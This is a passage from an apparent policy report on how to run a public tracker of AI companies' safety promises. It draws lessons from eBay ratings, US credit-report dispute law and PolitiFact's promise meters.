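To measure the extra income, Resnick and colleagues worked with John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson made up pairs of similar lots. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to be sold under his own name, and the other under one of seven new identities with no ratings. Buyers got the same service either way. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when Swanson used his own name. He sold 63% of the lots under that name and 56% under the new identities.

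At the median price of $14.99, the premium is worth about $1.20 a lot. A seller who takes the money and keeps the postcards gains at most about $15, which equals the premium on 12 or 13 lots. Swanson listed dozens of items a week, so cheating would have lost money overall if it had destroyed Swanson's whole reputation. However, one more negative rating would barely have changed a score of 2,000.

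The 8.1% premium is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about −1% to 19%. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only because Resnick and colleagues tested for an effect in one direction. Past customers may also have recognised Swanson's name, so some of the premium may reflect personal experience rather than the public score. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots and 11% on the newcomers' lots.

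In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues planted one or two negative ratings on three of the new seller identities and compared them with clean ones over 35 pairs of lots. The clean sellers sold 16 lots and the others 14, and prices did not differ measurably. The sample was small, but they suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the details. In support, they cite a finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Most readers of a commitment tracker will probably also miss breaches listed one click below a reassuring summary.

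*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much larger effect. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Some of these sellers may already have been getting worse, which would explain both the rating and the lost sales. But if the first bad mark does most of the harm, a company that already has one has less reason to avoid another.

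Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. A seller who is about to leave has little future income to protect. An AI developer that is running out of money or expects to be acquired may be in a similar position, so a clean record is weaker evidence of what it will do next.

### Fear of retaliation

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings in only about 1% of trades, but *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) cites an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of trades. The paper attributes the gap partly to fear of retaliation. A buyer who left a negative rating could expect one in return, and many buyers also sold things and needed a good score.

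Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 trades from 2006 and 2007. When both sides had left a bad rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. Some buyers avoided this by rating late. *Last Minute Feedback*, by Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, quotes one who held back bad ratings until the 90-day rating period was almost over, so the seller had no time to respond.

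Retaliation on eBay was rare, at under 1.2% of the trades in which both sides left a rating, because the threat was enough to keep buyers quiet. The AI Safety Index reviewers disagreed about what to conclude when a company has no known cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, and eBay is an example of how visible retaliation can be rare even when fear of it is widespread.

One remedy is to reveal both ratings at the same time, and another is to let only the buyer rate. Bolton and colleagues tested versions of both in a laboratory market with 192 students, where sellers chose what quality to deliver after the buyer had paid.

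| | Old eBay rules | Simultaneous ratings | Old rules plus a one-way rating by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in the total value of trade | – | 16% (could be chance) | 27% |

Both changes made scores more informative, but simultaneous ratings made people less likely to rate, probably because a kind rating could no longer prompt one in return. eBay chose the one-way rating in 2007 and published only averages, and only after a seller had received ten ratings, so that sellers could not tell who had given them low ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed ratings still left a positive rating in the open system. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of equally unhappy buyers who said so openly.

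In May 2008 eBay went further and barred sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 users through the change. Buyers' satisfaction, measured by the anonymous ratings, rose significantly, while sellers left the site no faster than before. Klein and colleagues conclude that existing sellers started to behave better. That is encouraging for anyone tracking AI companies, since the aim is to improve their conduct rather than drive them out of business.

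One-way ratings also let buyers blackmail sellers by demanding extras under threat of a bad rating. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) told sellers to report such threats and kept their right to reply publicly. eBay also stopped letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by agreement, since sellers could pester buyers into agreeing and buyers could sell their consent. Likewise, a tracker should not drop a ruling just because the company and the complainant have settled.

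An AI company's employees, outside testers and large customers know the most about its conduct, and all of them depend on the company for pay or access. A tracker can take their evidence in confidence, but eBay's method of hiding each rating in an average works only when many people submit ratings. If only four organisations have tested a model from the inside, the company can easily guess which of them complained. The tracker could then ask the testers and the company to submit their accounts before either has seen the other's, or base its ruling on documents that many people could have supplied.

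### Ratings that drift upwards

Ratings can lose their meaning even when nobody can retaliate for a bad one. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a website where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry. The site already revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so neither side could base its rating on the other's, but the share of freelancers' contracts that earned five stars still rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

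To test whether ratings had risen because freelancers improved, Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. They trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict a star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The comments became warmer, but that explained less than half of the rise, and the rest was inflation. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

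For ten months, the website also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ones rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The site then began to publish the private ratings as averages over batches of employers, so that freelancers generally could not tell who had given which rating. These ratings immediately started to rise.

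Fear of revenge cannot easily explain this inflation, since the employers were still mostly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues argue that employers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. Once nearly everyone has five stars, a four does harm, so a considerate employer gives a five, which inflates ratings further. The researchers see a tension between ratings that have consequences and ratings that are informative, and leave open whether any design can remove it.

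Their finding also raises a doubt about the eBay result, because Klein and colleagues had to assume that buyers used the anonymous ratings the same way before and after the 2008 change. Klein and colleagues can fairly defend this assumption because eBay printed a description beside each star, such as "quickly" for four stars on shipping speed, and because they were looking for a change around one date, not a trend over six years.

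A professional scorer has less reason to pity a large AI company than an employer has to pity a freelancer. But scorers who know that a ruling of "broken" could lose a company a government contract may look for reasons to avoid it. Written criteria for each ruling make this harder. A tracker can also check for drift by including a few old cases, with names and dates removed, in each year's work. If scorers in 2029 rule "kept" on evidence that led to "broken" in 2026, they have become more lenient. The same check would catch scorers who have become harsher, which is perhaps more likely in a group that campaigns on AI safety.

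### Fake reviews and bought reputations

Some reviewers have never dealt with the business they are rating. In an earlier version of their paper, Filippas and colleagues summarise two studies of such reviews. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Fakes are much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor, so a difference between the two sites that matches a hotel's incentives suggests fraud. Luca and Zervas studied restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had flagged as suspicious, and found that restaurants used fakes to promote themselves and to harm competitors. Their method depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter, which can flag honest reviews and miss skilful forgeries.

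The standard remedy is to accept ratings only from people who have completed a transaction, as eBay has done since 2000. This makes fake ratings harder to post but doesn't prevent them. When Resnick and colleagues needed fake negative ratings for their second experiment, they used invented accounts to buy postcards from their own new seller identities. Two of the complaints appeared within a minute of each other from accounts with no history, and the researchers suspect that buyers may have noticed.

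Sellers can also earn real ratings easily. eBay added people's ratings as buyers to their ratings as sellers, although paying for a parcel on time shows little about whether someone will ship one. In an early (2004) version of their paper, Cabral and Hortacsu describe sellers "buying" a reputation by building up favourable ratings through purchases.

This second kind of manipulation is the greater danger for a record of AI commitments. A flood of invented complaints would do little harm to a tracker that rules on evidence and does not count complaints, though checking them would take time. But a company could make and keep twenty easy promises, such as joining a forum or publishing a blog post, to dilute one serious breach. Its record would then show 95% of promises kept. A tracker can prevent this by sorting promises by importance before it rules on them, and by never publishing a single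 percentage across all of them.

### Starting again under a new name

A seller with a ruined score could register again and begin at zero. Cabral and Hortacsu's 2004 model implies that sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and perhaps return under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that if new names are free, buyers have to treat every newcomer somewhat badly, because otherwise a cheat loses nothing by starting over. This also hurts honest newcomers. Swanson gave the same good service under all seven new identities but earned less with them than under the established one.

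AI developers cannot change their names as easily as marketplace users can, since they need investors, staff and customers who know who they are. Some do rename themselves, as Zhipu AI did when it became Z.ai, and a tracker should carry the old rulings over to the new name. It should do the same after a merger, or when a company moves its models into a subsidiary.

When staff leave one developer to found another, it would be unfair to accuse the new company of breaking promises it did not make. Its entry should show that it has no record yet, so that readers do not mistake a blank for a perfect score. eBay similarly put a sunglasses icon beside new users for their first 30 days.

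### What ten promises can show

A busy eBay seller collects thousands of ratings, while an AI company may have ten commitments that a tracker can rule on. Some standard statistics show how little ten can establish. Suppose a company has some underlying rate at which it keeps promises, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a "uniform prior"). If it has kept k promises out of n, the best estimate of its rate is

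(k + 1) / (n + 2)

and the full range of plausible rates follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. A lab that kept 8 of 10 therefore has an estimated rate of 9/12, or 0.75.

| Promises kept | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None judged yet | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
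| 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

Two companies can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap widely, as those for 5 of 10 and 8 of 10 do. On the same assumptions, there is a 91% chance that the company with 8 is more reliable than the one with 5. But readers of a league table are also likely to compare neighbours, and the chance that a company with 8 is more reliable than one with 7 is only 68%. In a table of sixteen companies scored on ten promises each, most neighbours would be tied or one point apart.

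The intervals matter when readers use a company's record to predict how it will handle its next promise. If they only want to know how many of these ten promises the company kept, the answer is 8, and the only doubt is whether the tracker ruled correctly. As predictions, the intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that every promise is equally hard to keep and that breaches are independent. A company under commercial pressure may well break several promises at once.

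A single breach can still be informative. Resnick and colleagues found that among eBay sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings, those with no earlier complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one. Among sellers with more than 500 positive ratings, one old complaint made no detectable difference. But the comparison of small sellers used more than 3,000 sales, and there are not thousands of AI developers to compare to learn what a first broken promise predicts. Readers will usually learn more from the details of the breach, such as whether the company disclosed it and what it changed afterwards.

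### How AI developers differ from eBay sellers

In 2007 eBay had 84 million active traders, so an occasional wrong rating hardly mattered, and a buyer who distrusted one seller could find another. A tracker of AI companies may cover only fifteen, so each error affects a large part of the record, and a customer who needs one of the best models has few suppliers to choose from. Each ruling therefore has to be reliable on its own, because the tracker can't depend on averages to offset careless rulings as eBay could with ratings.

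Promises also vary in importance far more than online purchases do. The freelancing site weighted each rating by the price of the job, so a $5,000 project had more influence than a $50 one. A promise to secure model weights has no price, so the people running a tracker have to judge how important it is, and reasonable people will disagree with their judgment.

The biggest difference is who judges. An eBay buyer can see whether the postcards match the description and then decide whether to buy from that seller again. Most customers of an AI company cannot see whether it ran a safety test, and the people endangered by a skipped test may never have bought anything from it. An outside tracker has no rating of its own for the company to damage in retaliation, and no purchase to be pleased or angry about. But it also lacks the buyer's first-hand knowledge and cannot take its business elsewhere.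 Swanson's customers seem to have ignored negative ratings one click away, even with their own money at stake, so a tracker should not expect AI customers to go looking for its website. Its rulings will probably have more effect if they appear in the forms that governments and large firms already fill in when they choose a supplier.

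## Consumer credit reports: accuracy duties and the right to dispute

If governments and large firms consult a tracker when they choose an AI supplier, a wrong ruling could cost a company a contract. In the United States, a credit report, which records how someone has handled debt, can similarly determine whether that person gets a mortgage, a flat or a job. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, as amended, sets out the duties that companies compiling these reports have to the people in them.

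### Who does what

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile consumer credit reports. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), about 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other suppliers voluntarily sent them records on roughly 200 million people. The bureaus match each record to a person and sell the resulting reports to lenders, insurers and other users. They often include a credit score, a number that sums up the risk of lending to that person.

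The person in the report is not the bureau's customer and cannot opt out. Bureaus have a commercial reason to be accurate, because lenders would not pay for useless reports. But a lender who approves a borrower because the report omitted a default finds out when the payments stop, while a lender who rejects a good borrower over a false default usually never learns of the mistake. Lenders are therefore more likely to complain about missing defaults than about false ones. Similarly, a customer who avoids an AI developer because of a tracker's wrong ruling will probably never discover the error, and only the developer has a reason to look for it.

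### The rules, and what they would mean for a tracker

Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", so an error in a report does not by itself break the law if the bureau's procedures are sound. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told the Senate in 2013 about a case against HireRight, a background-checking company. The FTC alleged that HireRight had listed the same criminal offence several times in one report and had included other people's records. HireRight paid a $2.6m penalty. An AI tracker could easily duplicate entries in the same way. One missing safety report may breach a White House pledge, the Seoul pledge and the company's own framework, and it will look like three separate lapses unless the tracker links the entries.

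People also have a right to see their own credit files and to get a free copy from each national bureau every year. The nearest equivalent for a public track record is to send a company its draft entry and the evidence before publication. The researchers who scored the White House pledges did not do this.

Anyone who finds a mistake can dispute it. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau a deadline for each step, and most of the steps would suit a tracker.

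| Step in a credit dispute | Time allowed | Version for a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau sends the dispute and all relevant information to the supplier | 5 business days | Send the appeal to the original scorer and, where safe, to the complainant |
| The bureau investigates, free of charge | 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends new information | Decide in 30 days, with one extension for new evidence |
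| The bureau tells the consumer the result | 5 business days after it finishes | Publish the decision with reasons |
| The bureau explains how it checked, if asked | 15 days | Publish the method along with the decision |
| The bureau warns the consumer that it has restored a deleted item, which the supplier must first certify | 5 business days | Restore a withdrawn ruling only on new evidence, and tell the company |

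The bureau must correct or delete any information that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. It can reject a frivolous dispute, but must give its reasons within five business days and identify any information it still needs. If the consumer asks, it must also notify people who received the faulty report in the past six months, or the past two years for employers. If a tracker corrects only its website, the old ruling remains in every news story and purchasing file that relied on it, so the tracker should keep a list of known users and send them corrections.

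The suppliers also have to investigate disputes, correct their mistakes and avoid reporting information that they know or have good reason to believe is wrong. Asset Acceptance, a company that buys unpaid debts, agreed to a $2.5m judgment after the FTC accused it of breaking that last rule, along with rules on debt collection. An AI tracker's suppliers include employees, outside testers, journalists and rival companies. The tracker can require them to provide documents, declare their interests and report any mistake they discover later. But penalizing honest errors would be unwise, because the few insiders who know what happened could stop talking.

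When an investigation fails to settle a dispute, the consumer can add a statement to the file. The bureau may limit it to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it, and must include the statement or a summary in later reports that contain the disputed item. A lender who looks only at the score will probably never read the statement. A tracker would have the same problem if it put a company's reply on a web page but listed only the ruling "broken" in its data file. The data file needs a column showing that the company disputes the ruling.

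A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell that person, who can then get a free copy and dispute it. Public agencies that use a tracker to choose suppliers could likewise notify the companies they reject because of it. Those notices would also show the tracker's operators which of their rulings had led to rejections.

Bureaus generally have to remove missed payments and most other negative items after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. These limits do not apply to reports for very large loans or well-paid jobs, and the Act sets no time limit on favourable information.

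### Protection from defamation suits

When a bureau shows people their files, it gives them evidence they could use in a lawsuit. The Act therefore bars most claims of defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence based on what these disclosures reveal. This protects bureaus, those who supply them with information and the users of reports, but not someone who supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. Consumers can still sue over many violations of the Act, such as a bureau's failure to investigate a dispute properly.

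No similar law protects trackers of AI companies. In the United States, a large AI developer suing for defamation over a ruling on its safety promises would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the tracker knew the ruling was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A tracker that asked for comment, saved its evidence and answered appeals on time would be hard to portray as reckless. The tracker would be more exposed in England, where a publisher that relies on truth as a defence has to prove that its statement was true, although a company must first show serious financial loss.

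A legislature could similarly protect trackers that publish their evidence, invite a reply before publication and decide appeals by a deadline, unless they knew a ruling was false. The Act doesn't withdraw a bureau's protection when it mishandles a particular dispute, so consumers have to bring a separate claim. A tracker would have a stronger reason to follow the procedure if its protection depended on doing so. But a rich company could then spend years arguing in court about whether a small nonprofit had followed every step, so the conditions should be few and easy to prove with dated emails.

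### How many credit reports are wrong?

In 2003 Congress told the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports. For the main study, 1,001 people reviewed a total of 2,968 of their credit reports with a trained helper. When they found a possible mistake that could affect their credit score, they disputed it through the normal legal process. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, calculated what each person's score would be if they were right. The researchers then obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed.

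| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possible error | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one change to a report | 206 | 21% |
| Got a change on every disputed item | 97 | 9.7% |
| Had a change in credit score | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5.2% |

The people in the last row could probably have gotten cheaper car loans. Most score changes were small, but the FTC reported that about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

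The 5.2% is a share of people. The same corrections moved 2.2% of reports, and about 20% of the people who had filed disputes, to a better tier. PERC (2017), a research group that had run a similar study for the credit industry, compared the FTC's 2.2% with its own figure of 0.5% but mistakenly called the 2.2% a share of participants. It considered the two studies' results very similar in practice, although the FTC's figure is about four times its own. A tracker that publishes an error rate should state whether the rate is a share of rulings, companies or appeals.

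Only 3.9% of the people invited to join the FTC's study accepted, though the FTC found that they resembled those who did not in most of the ways that might affect credit scores. A larger problem is that the FTC counted an error as confirmed if a bureau changed the report. Bureaus also have to delete true items that the supplier fails to verify, so some of the 206 people may have had accurate reports. The 56 people whose reports were not changed may also have been right to dispute them. The FTC's range for people with a confirmed error, 10% to 21%, is therefore a fairer summary than the "one in five" in its press release.

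The study also could not measure errors in people's favour, because participants mostly disputed items that hurt them. Scores rose in 195 of the 211 reports where they changed. AI companies likewise would not appeal when a tracker wrongly ruled that they had kept a promise, so their appeals can lower its false-alarm rate but will not help it find breaches it missed. Appeals from critics would help, as would an outside team that rechecked a random sample of both favourable and unfavourable rulings.

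Of the 165 participants in the main study who had at least one disputed item left unchanged, 121 took part in a later FTC follow-up. In its announcement, the FTC said that 37 now accepted the disputed information and 84 still believed that some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up. These people may have been mistaken, but a bureau that treats every abandoned dispute as settled will overestimate its accuracy. The FTC also found that negative information a bureau had removed had reappeared in two people's reports, about 1% of those whose reports had changed.

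### Why disputes still fail

Bureaus have long sent disputes to suppliers through an automated system that reduces the consumer's explanation to a short standard code, such as "not mine". The supplier can compare the code with its own records and reply that the account is correct. If those records contain the mistake, checking them repeats it. The FTC's 2012 report notes the National Consumer Law Center's criticism that this automation makes some errors impossible to dispute effectively, even when everyone follows the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that people were still complaining in 2025 that the bureaus simply took suppliers' word.

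Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, could not get a mistake corrected even with the lender's help. ProPublica (2026) reported that a $240,000 student loan belonging to her former husband had cut her credit score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and once through the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. She then sent a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued in January 2026, and ProPublica (2026) later reported that TransUnion had settled shortly after the first article appeared.

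Part of the reason is cost. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items each, or one every 32 seconds over a 2,000-hour working year, which is too little time to read a letter and call a lender. Software presumably handled many of the items, and TransUnion says it has since hired more people.

The bureaus' answers also show little sign of individual attention. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found near-identical replies that the bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. It also found that only Equifax had recorded any cases in which its first investigation uncovered a supplier's error. The other two companies' suppliers almost certainly made errors too, so Experian and TransUnion probably either missed them or didn't record them.

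An AI tracker would repeat this failure if it let the original scorer decide appeals. The appeal form should also let a company explain exactly what is wrong and say whether it disputes the facts or the meaning of the promise. For example, a code for "inaccurate" would not convey OpenAI's objection to the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation.

### Weaker federal oversight

For years the CFPB pressured the bureaus by forwarding complaints, requiring answers and publishing data on the results. ProPublica found that the share of complaints that ended in relief, usually a change to the report, rose about tenfold from 2020 under the Biden administration. In February 2025 Russell Vought became the agency's acting director and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. He also tried to dismiss most of the staff, but a lawsuit has partly blocked this. The three bureaus' practices then diverged.

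| Bureau | CFPB enforcement | Complaints closed with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | $15m settlement in January 2025, with five years of required compliance after the reforms | No similar decline |
| Experian | Sued over its handling of disputes; case still active in March 2026 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | Planned action never filed; a separate lawsuit dropped in February 2025 | Roughly halved by October 2025 |

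Equifax, the company under a binding order, may be the only one that kept helping consumers, but three companies are too few to show that the order was the reason, and it did not specifically mention CFPB complaints. The bureaus also say that many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative items on their reports, including accurate ones. Credit reporting complaints reached 5.8 million in 2025, and the CFPB attributes part of the growth to these firms, social media influencers and AI tools.

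In June 2026 the CFPB said that companies had used different definitions of relief, which further weakens the data. It also said that the three bureaus together had closed 2.1 million complaints with relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Since Experian gave relief in fewer than 1% of cases, nearly all of that total must have come from the other two. The drop in Experian's relief rate is too large to ignore, but some of it could come from a change in how the company labels its answers. A tracker can avoid this confusion by defining the possible outcomes of an appeal before it opens any appeals, and by publishing the reasons for each decision as well as the label.

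The CFPB has also made complaints harder to file. Since 4 February 2026, people have had to click through warnings not to submit a credit reporting complaint unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The CFPB argues that some people use complaints to avoid the Act's dispute process. Chi Chi Wu of the law center replied, in a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, that the law creating the agency does not require people to dispute first.

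The new condition is also hard to apply because consumers and bureaus disagree about whether a consumer has already filed a dispute. About 90% of complainants told the CFPB that they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually reported prior attempts at a higher rate than consumers did. A tracker could prevent such disagreements by issuing a dated receipt for every appeal and listing all appeals publicly.

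Outsiders will now find it harder to see what goes wrong in credit reporting. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) will stop publishing people's own accounts of their problems. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) connects this change to an approach friendlier to business. The CFPB has also proposed supervising fewer of the smaller credit reporting companies, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

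The FTC can still bring cases but cannot routinely inspect the bureaus, so enforcement depends more on states and private lawsuits. Lawsuits can be effective when one mistake harms many people. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that Equifax agreed to pay $100m over a coding error that sent lenders wrong scores for three weeks in 2022. But lawsuits are a poor remedy for someone who needs one false debt removed before buying a house.

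An AI tracker would have no regulator to make it answer appeals on time, but it could at least make its failures visible by publishing the date of each appeal and decision, and the share of rulings it changed.

### Why an AI company needs different rules

The Act protects individuals from more powerful companies. A tracker would usually be much weaker than the companies it judges, so copying the Act's rules unchanged would help those companies.

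Credit bureaus must delete disputed information that they can't verify, but this rule would not suit a tracker of AI companies' commitments. In a credit dispute, the lender makes the accusation and holds the records, so it is fair to delete a debt that the lender can't support. When a tracker rules that an AI company broke a commitment, the accused company holds most of the records. If the tracker deleted every ruling it couldn't verify, the company could get unfavorable rulings removed by refusing to answer questions.

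The tracker should therefore rule a commitment "broken" only if its evidence is strong enough without the company's help. If the company says that private records prove otherwise, it should show them to the tracker, or to an assessor both sides accept, before the deadline. If it refuses, the ruling should stay and the entry should mention the refusal. If the original evidence turns out to be weak, the tracker should change the ruling to "no public evidence" and keep the entry. This is less generous to the company than the Act is to consumers, but an AI company can produce its own test logs far more easily than Sheppard could get three bureaus to read a letter.

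An AI company with a large legal department could also challenge each ruling repeatedly until a small tracker ran out of time. The Act's rule on frivolous disputes offers a partial answer, and a tracker could allow one full appeal per ruling and reopen the case only for new evidence. It should still read each request before rejecting it. Goodwin reports that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, which could exclude honest people who used ChatGPT to write theirs.

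The seven-year limit is the hardest rule to transfer. It makes sense for individuals, because someone who missed payments at 23 may be a reliable borrower at 30, and a permanent mark would give them less reason to improve. Companies can change too, especially under new management. But a company that broke one serious promise every eight years would have a clean record for the year before each new breach. Breaches of the 2023 White House pledges would start to disappear in 2030, perhaps as the same companies were asking the public to trust them with much more powerful systems.

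Removing only the bad entries would also distort the rest of the record. Suppose a company kept seven promises and broke three, all more than seven years ago. The formula used earlier for eBay-style records estimates that it keeps about 67% of its promises. If only the breaches expire, the estimate rises to 89%, although the company has done nothing new.

A tracker should keep every entry and its date permanently. Any summary should cover the same recent period for kept and broken promises. The tracker should also show what the company changed after each breach. A reformed company could then point to a good recent record, and readers could check whether it had promised to reform before.

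## Political fact-checking and promise meters

Politicians' promises, like those of AI companies, are public, often vague, and rarely enforceable in court. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, has tracked presidents' campaign promises since 2009. The Tampa Bay Times started the site in 2007, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute now owns it. Political scientists have also studied whether politicians keep their promises, using stricter methods and far more promises.

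### How PolitiFact tracks a president's promises

PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* defines a promise as "a prospective statement of an action or outcome that is verifiable". Reporters look for promises in speeches, television appearances, position papers and campaign websites. According to *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump's promises* (Jacobson, 2025), the candidate must have made the promise personally and during the campaign. The MAGA-Meter therefore excludes Trump's plans for Greenland and the Panama Canal, which he first raised after he had won. Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, explains this rule in the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025).

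The cut-off prevents reporters from adding a promise because they already know that the president has broken it. It also means that the list becomes less relevant over time. Joe Biden's included many promises about COVID-19 but none about inflation, which was a minor issue in 2020 and a major one by 2024. AI developers make promises all year and have no election day to set a cut-off, but a tracker could get the same protection by closing its list every December and following each year's promises as a separate group.

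A closed list of promises can still be selective. PolitiFact tracked more than 500 promises by Barack Obama, 102 from Trump's first campaign, 99 by Biden and 75 from Trump's 2024 campaign. In 2017 it described the 102 as some of Trump's most significant pledges. Deciding which pledges are significant requires judgement, but readers can email PolitiFact about promises it has missed.

Every promise starts as "Not Yet Rated" and may then move to "In the Works" or "Stalled", sometimes more than once. By the end of the president's term, PolitiFact gives it one of three final ratings. "Promise Kept" means the president mostly or completely fulfilled it. "Compromise" means the president achieved substantially less than promised, but still something significant. "Promise Broken" covers the rest, including promises that Congress blocked. PolitiFact changes "Promise Kept" to "Promise Broken" if the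 president later reverses course.

PolitiFact's published definitions of "Promise Kept" are not entirely consistent. According to an article carried by Poynter (2024), only full enactment earns that rating, so a promise that a president had nine-tenths fulfilled would count as a compromise, although it would count as kept under the other definition.

PolitiFact explains clearly who decides its better-known ratings, which judge whether politicians' statements are true. The reporter suggests a rating and agrees on it with an editor, who takes it to two more editors. The three editors discuss, among other things, how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before. They then vote, and two votes decide the rating. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), if someone later finds a significant mistake, PolitiFact reconvenes the panel and puts any correction at the top of the article.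 PolitiFact describes no such vote for promises, although a final "Promise Broken" is at least as serious as a "False".

The table shows the final results for Biden and two counts for Trump's first term. The Biden results and the later Trump count come from *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025). The earlier Trump count comes from *Trump's term ends with half of his campaign promises unachieved* (Greenberg, 2021).

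| | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Kept or compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, 99 promises | 33 | 32 | 34 | 66% |
| Trump's first term, 102 promises, counted in 2021 | 25 | 23 | 54 | 47% |
| Trump's first term, counted in 2025 | 24 | 23 | 55 | 46% |

One of Trump's promises seems to have moved from "kept" to "broken" after he left office. There may be a good reason, but Jacobson and Putterman do not mention the change. It is tiny compared with Refinitiv's rewriting of its ESG scores, but a reader who noticed it would have to compare 102 entries to find out what had happened.

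The table also shows how much a headline depends on the middle category. "Biden kept a third of his promises" and "Biden at least partly kept two-thirds of his promises" are both accurate. An AI tracker with a category for partial compliance should report all three numbers and not allow anyone, including its own press office, to reduce them to one.

Totals from the middle of a term are even less comparable. PolitiFact usually waits until late in a term before rating a promise as broken, because the president may still act on it. The number of kept promises can still rise too. Biden's was about 29 in August 2024, according to the article in Poynter, and 33 at the end of his term.

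### Rating results when the promise was about conduct

In his 2016 campaign, Trump said he would not cut Social Security (the state pension), Medicare (public health insurance for older people) or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). PolitiFact split this sentence into three entries. It rated *Make no cuts to Social Security* as kept, *Make no cuts to Medicare* as a compromise and *Make no cuts to Medicaid* as broken. A single rating would have hidden these differences.

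The Social Security rating caused an uproar in July 2020, because Trump had repeatedly proposed cuts to parts of the programme and Congress had ignored him. Fox News' *PolitiFact faces backlash for explaining why Trump 'kept' campaign promise* (2020) collected the reactions, including one reporter's comparison of the ruling to resolving to lose weight and then having a shark bite off your leg. PolitiFact replied that it rates verifiable outcomes, not attempts, but conceded that this was "a weird one".

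PolitiFact's rule of rating outcomes usually makes sense for presidents, because anyone can check whether a law passed, but people often disagree about whether a president tried hard enough. The rule is also strict, since a president who fought for a bill and lost still gets "Promise Broken". But Trump had promised something about his own behaviour ("I'm not going to cut"), and under the rule he got credit for what other people did.

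Most AI commitments are also about the company's own behaviour, so a tracker that copied the rule would often make this mistake. Suppose two developers promise to protect their model weights with certain security measures. One takes all of them, but a foreign intelligence service steals its weights anyway. The other takes none, and nobody tries to steal its weights. If ratings depended only on whether a theft occurred, the careless company would have the better record. Ratings should instead follow the wording of each promise and depend on results only where the company promised results. If a government stops a company from releasing a model that the company had promised to withhold, the promise is technically unbroken, but the entry should prominently describe the company's attempt to release it.

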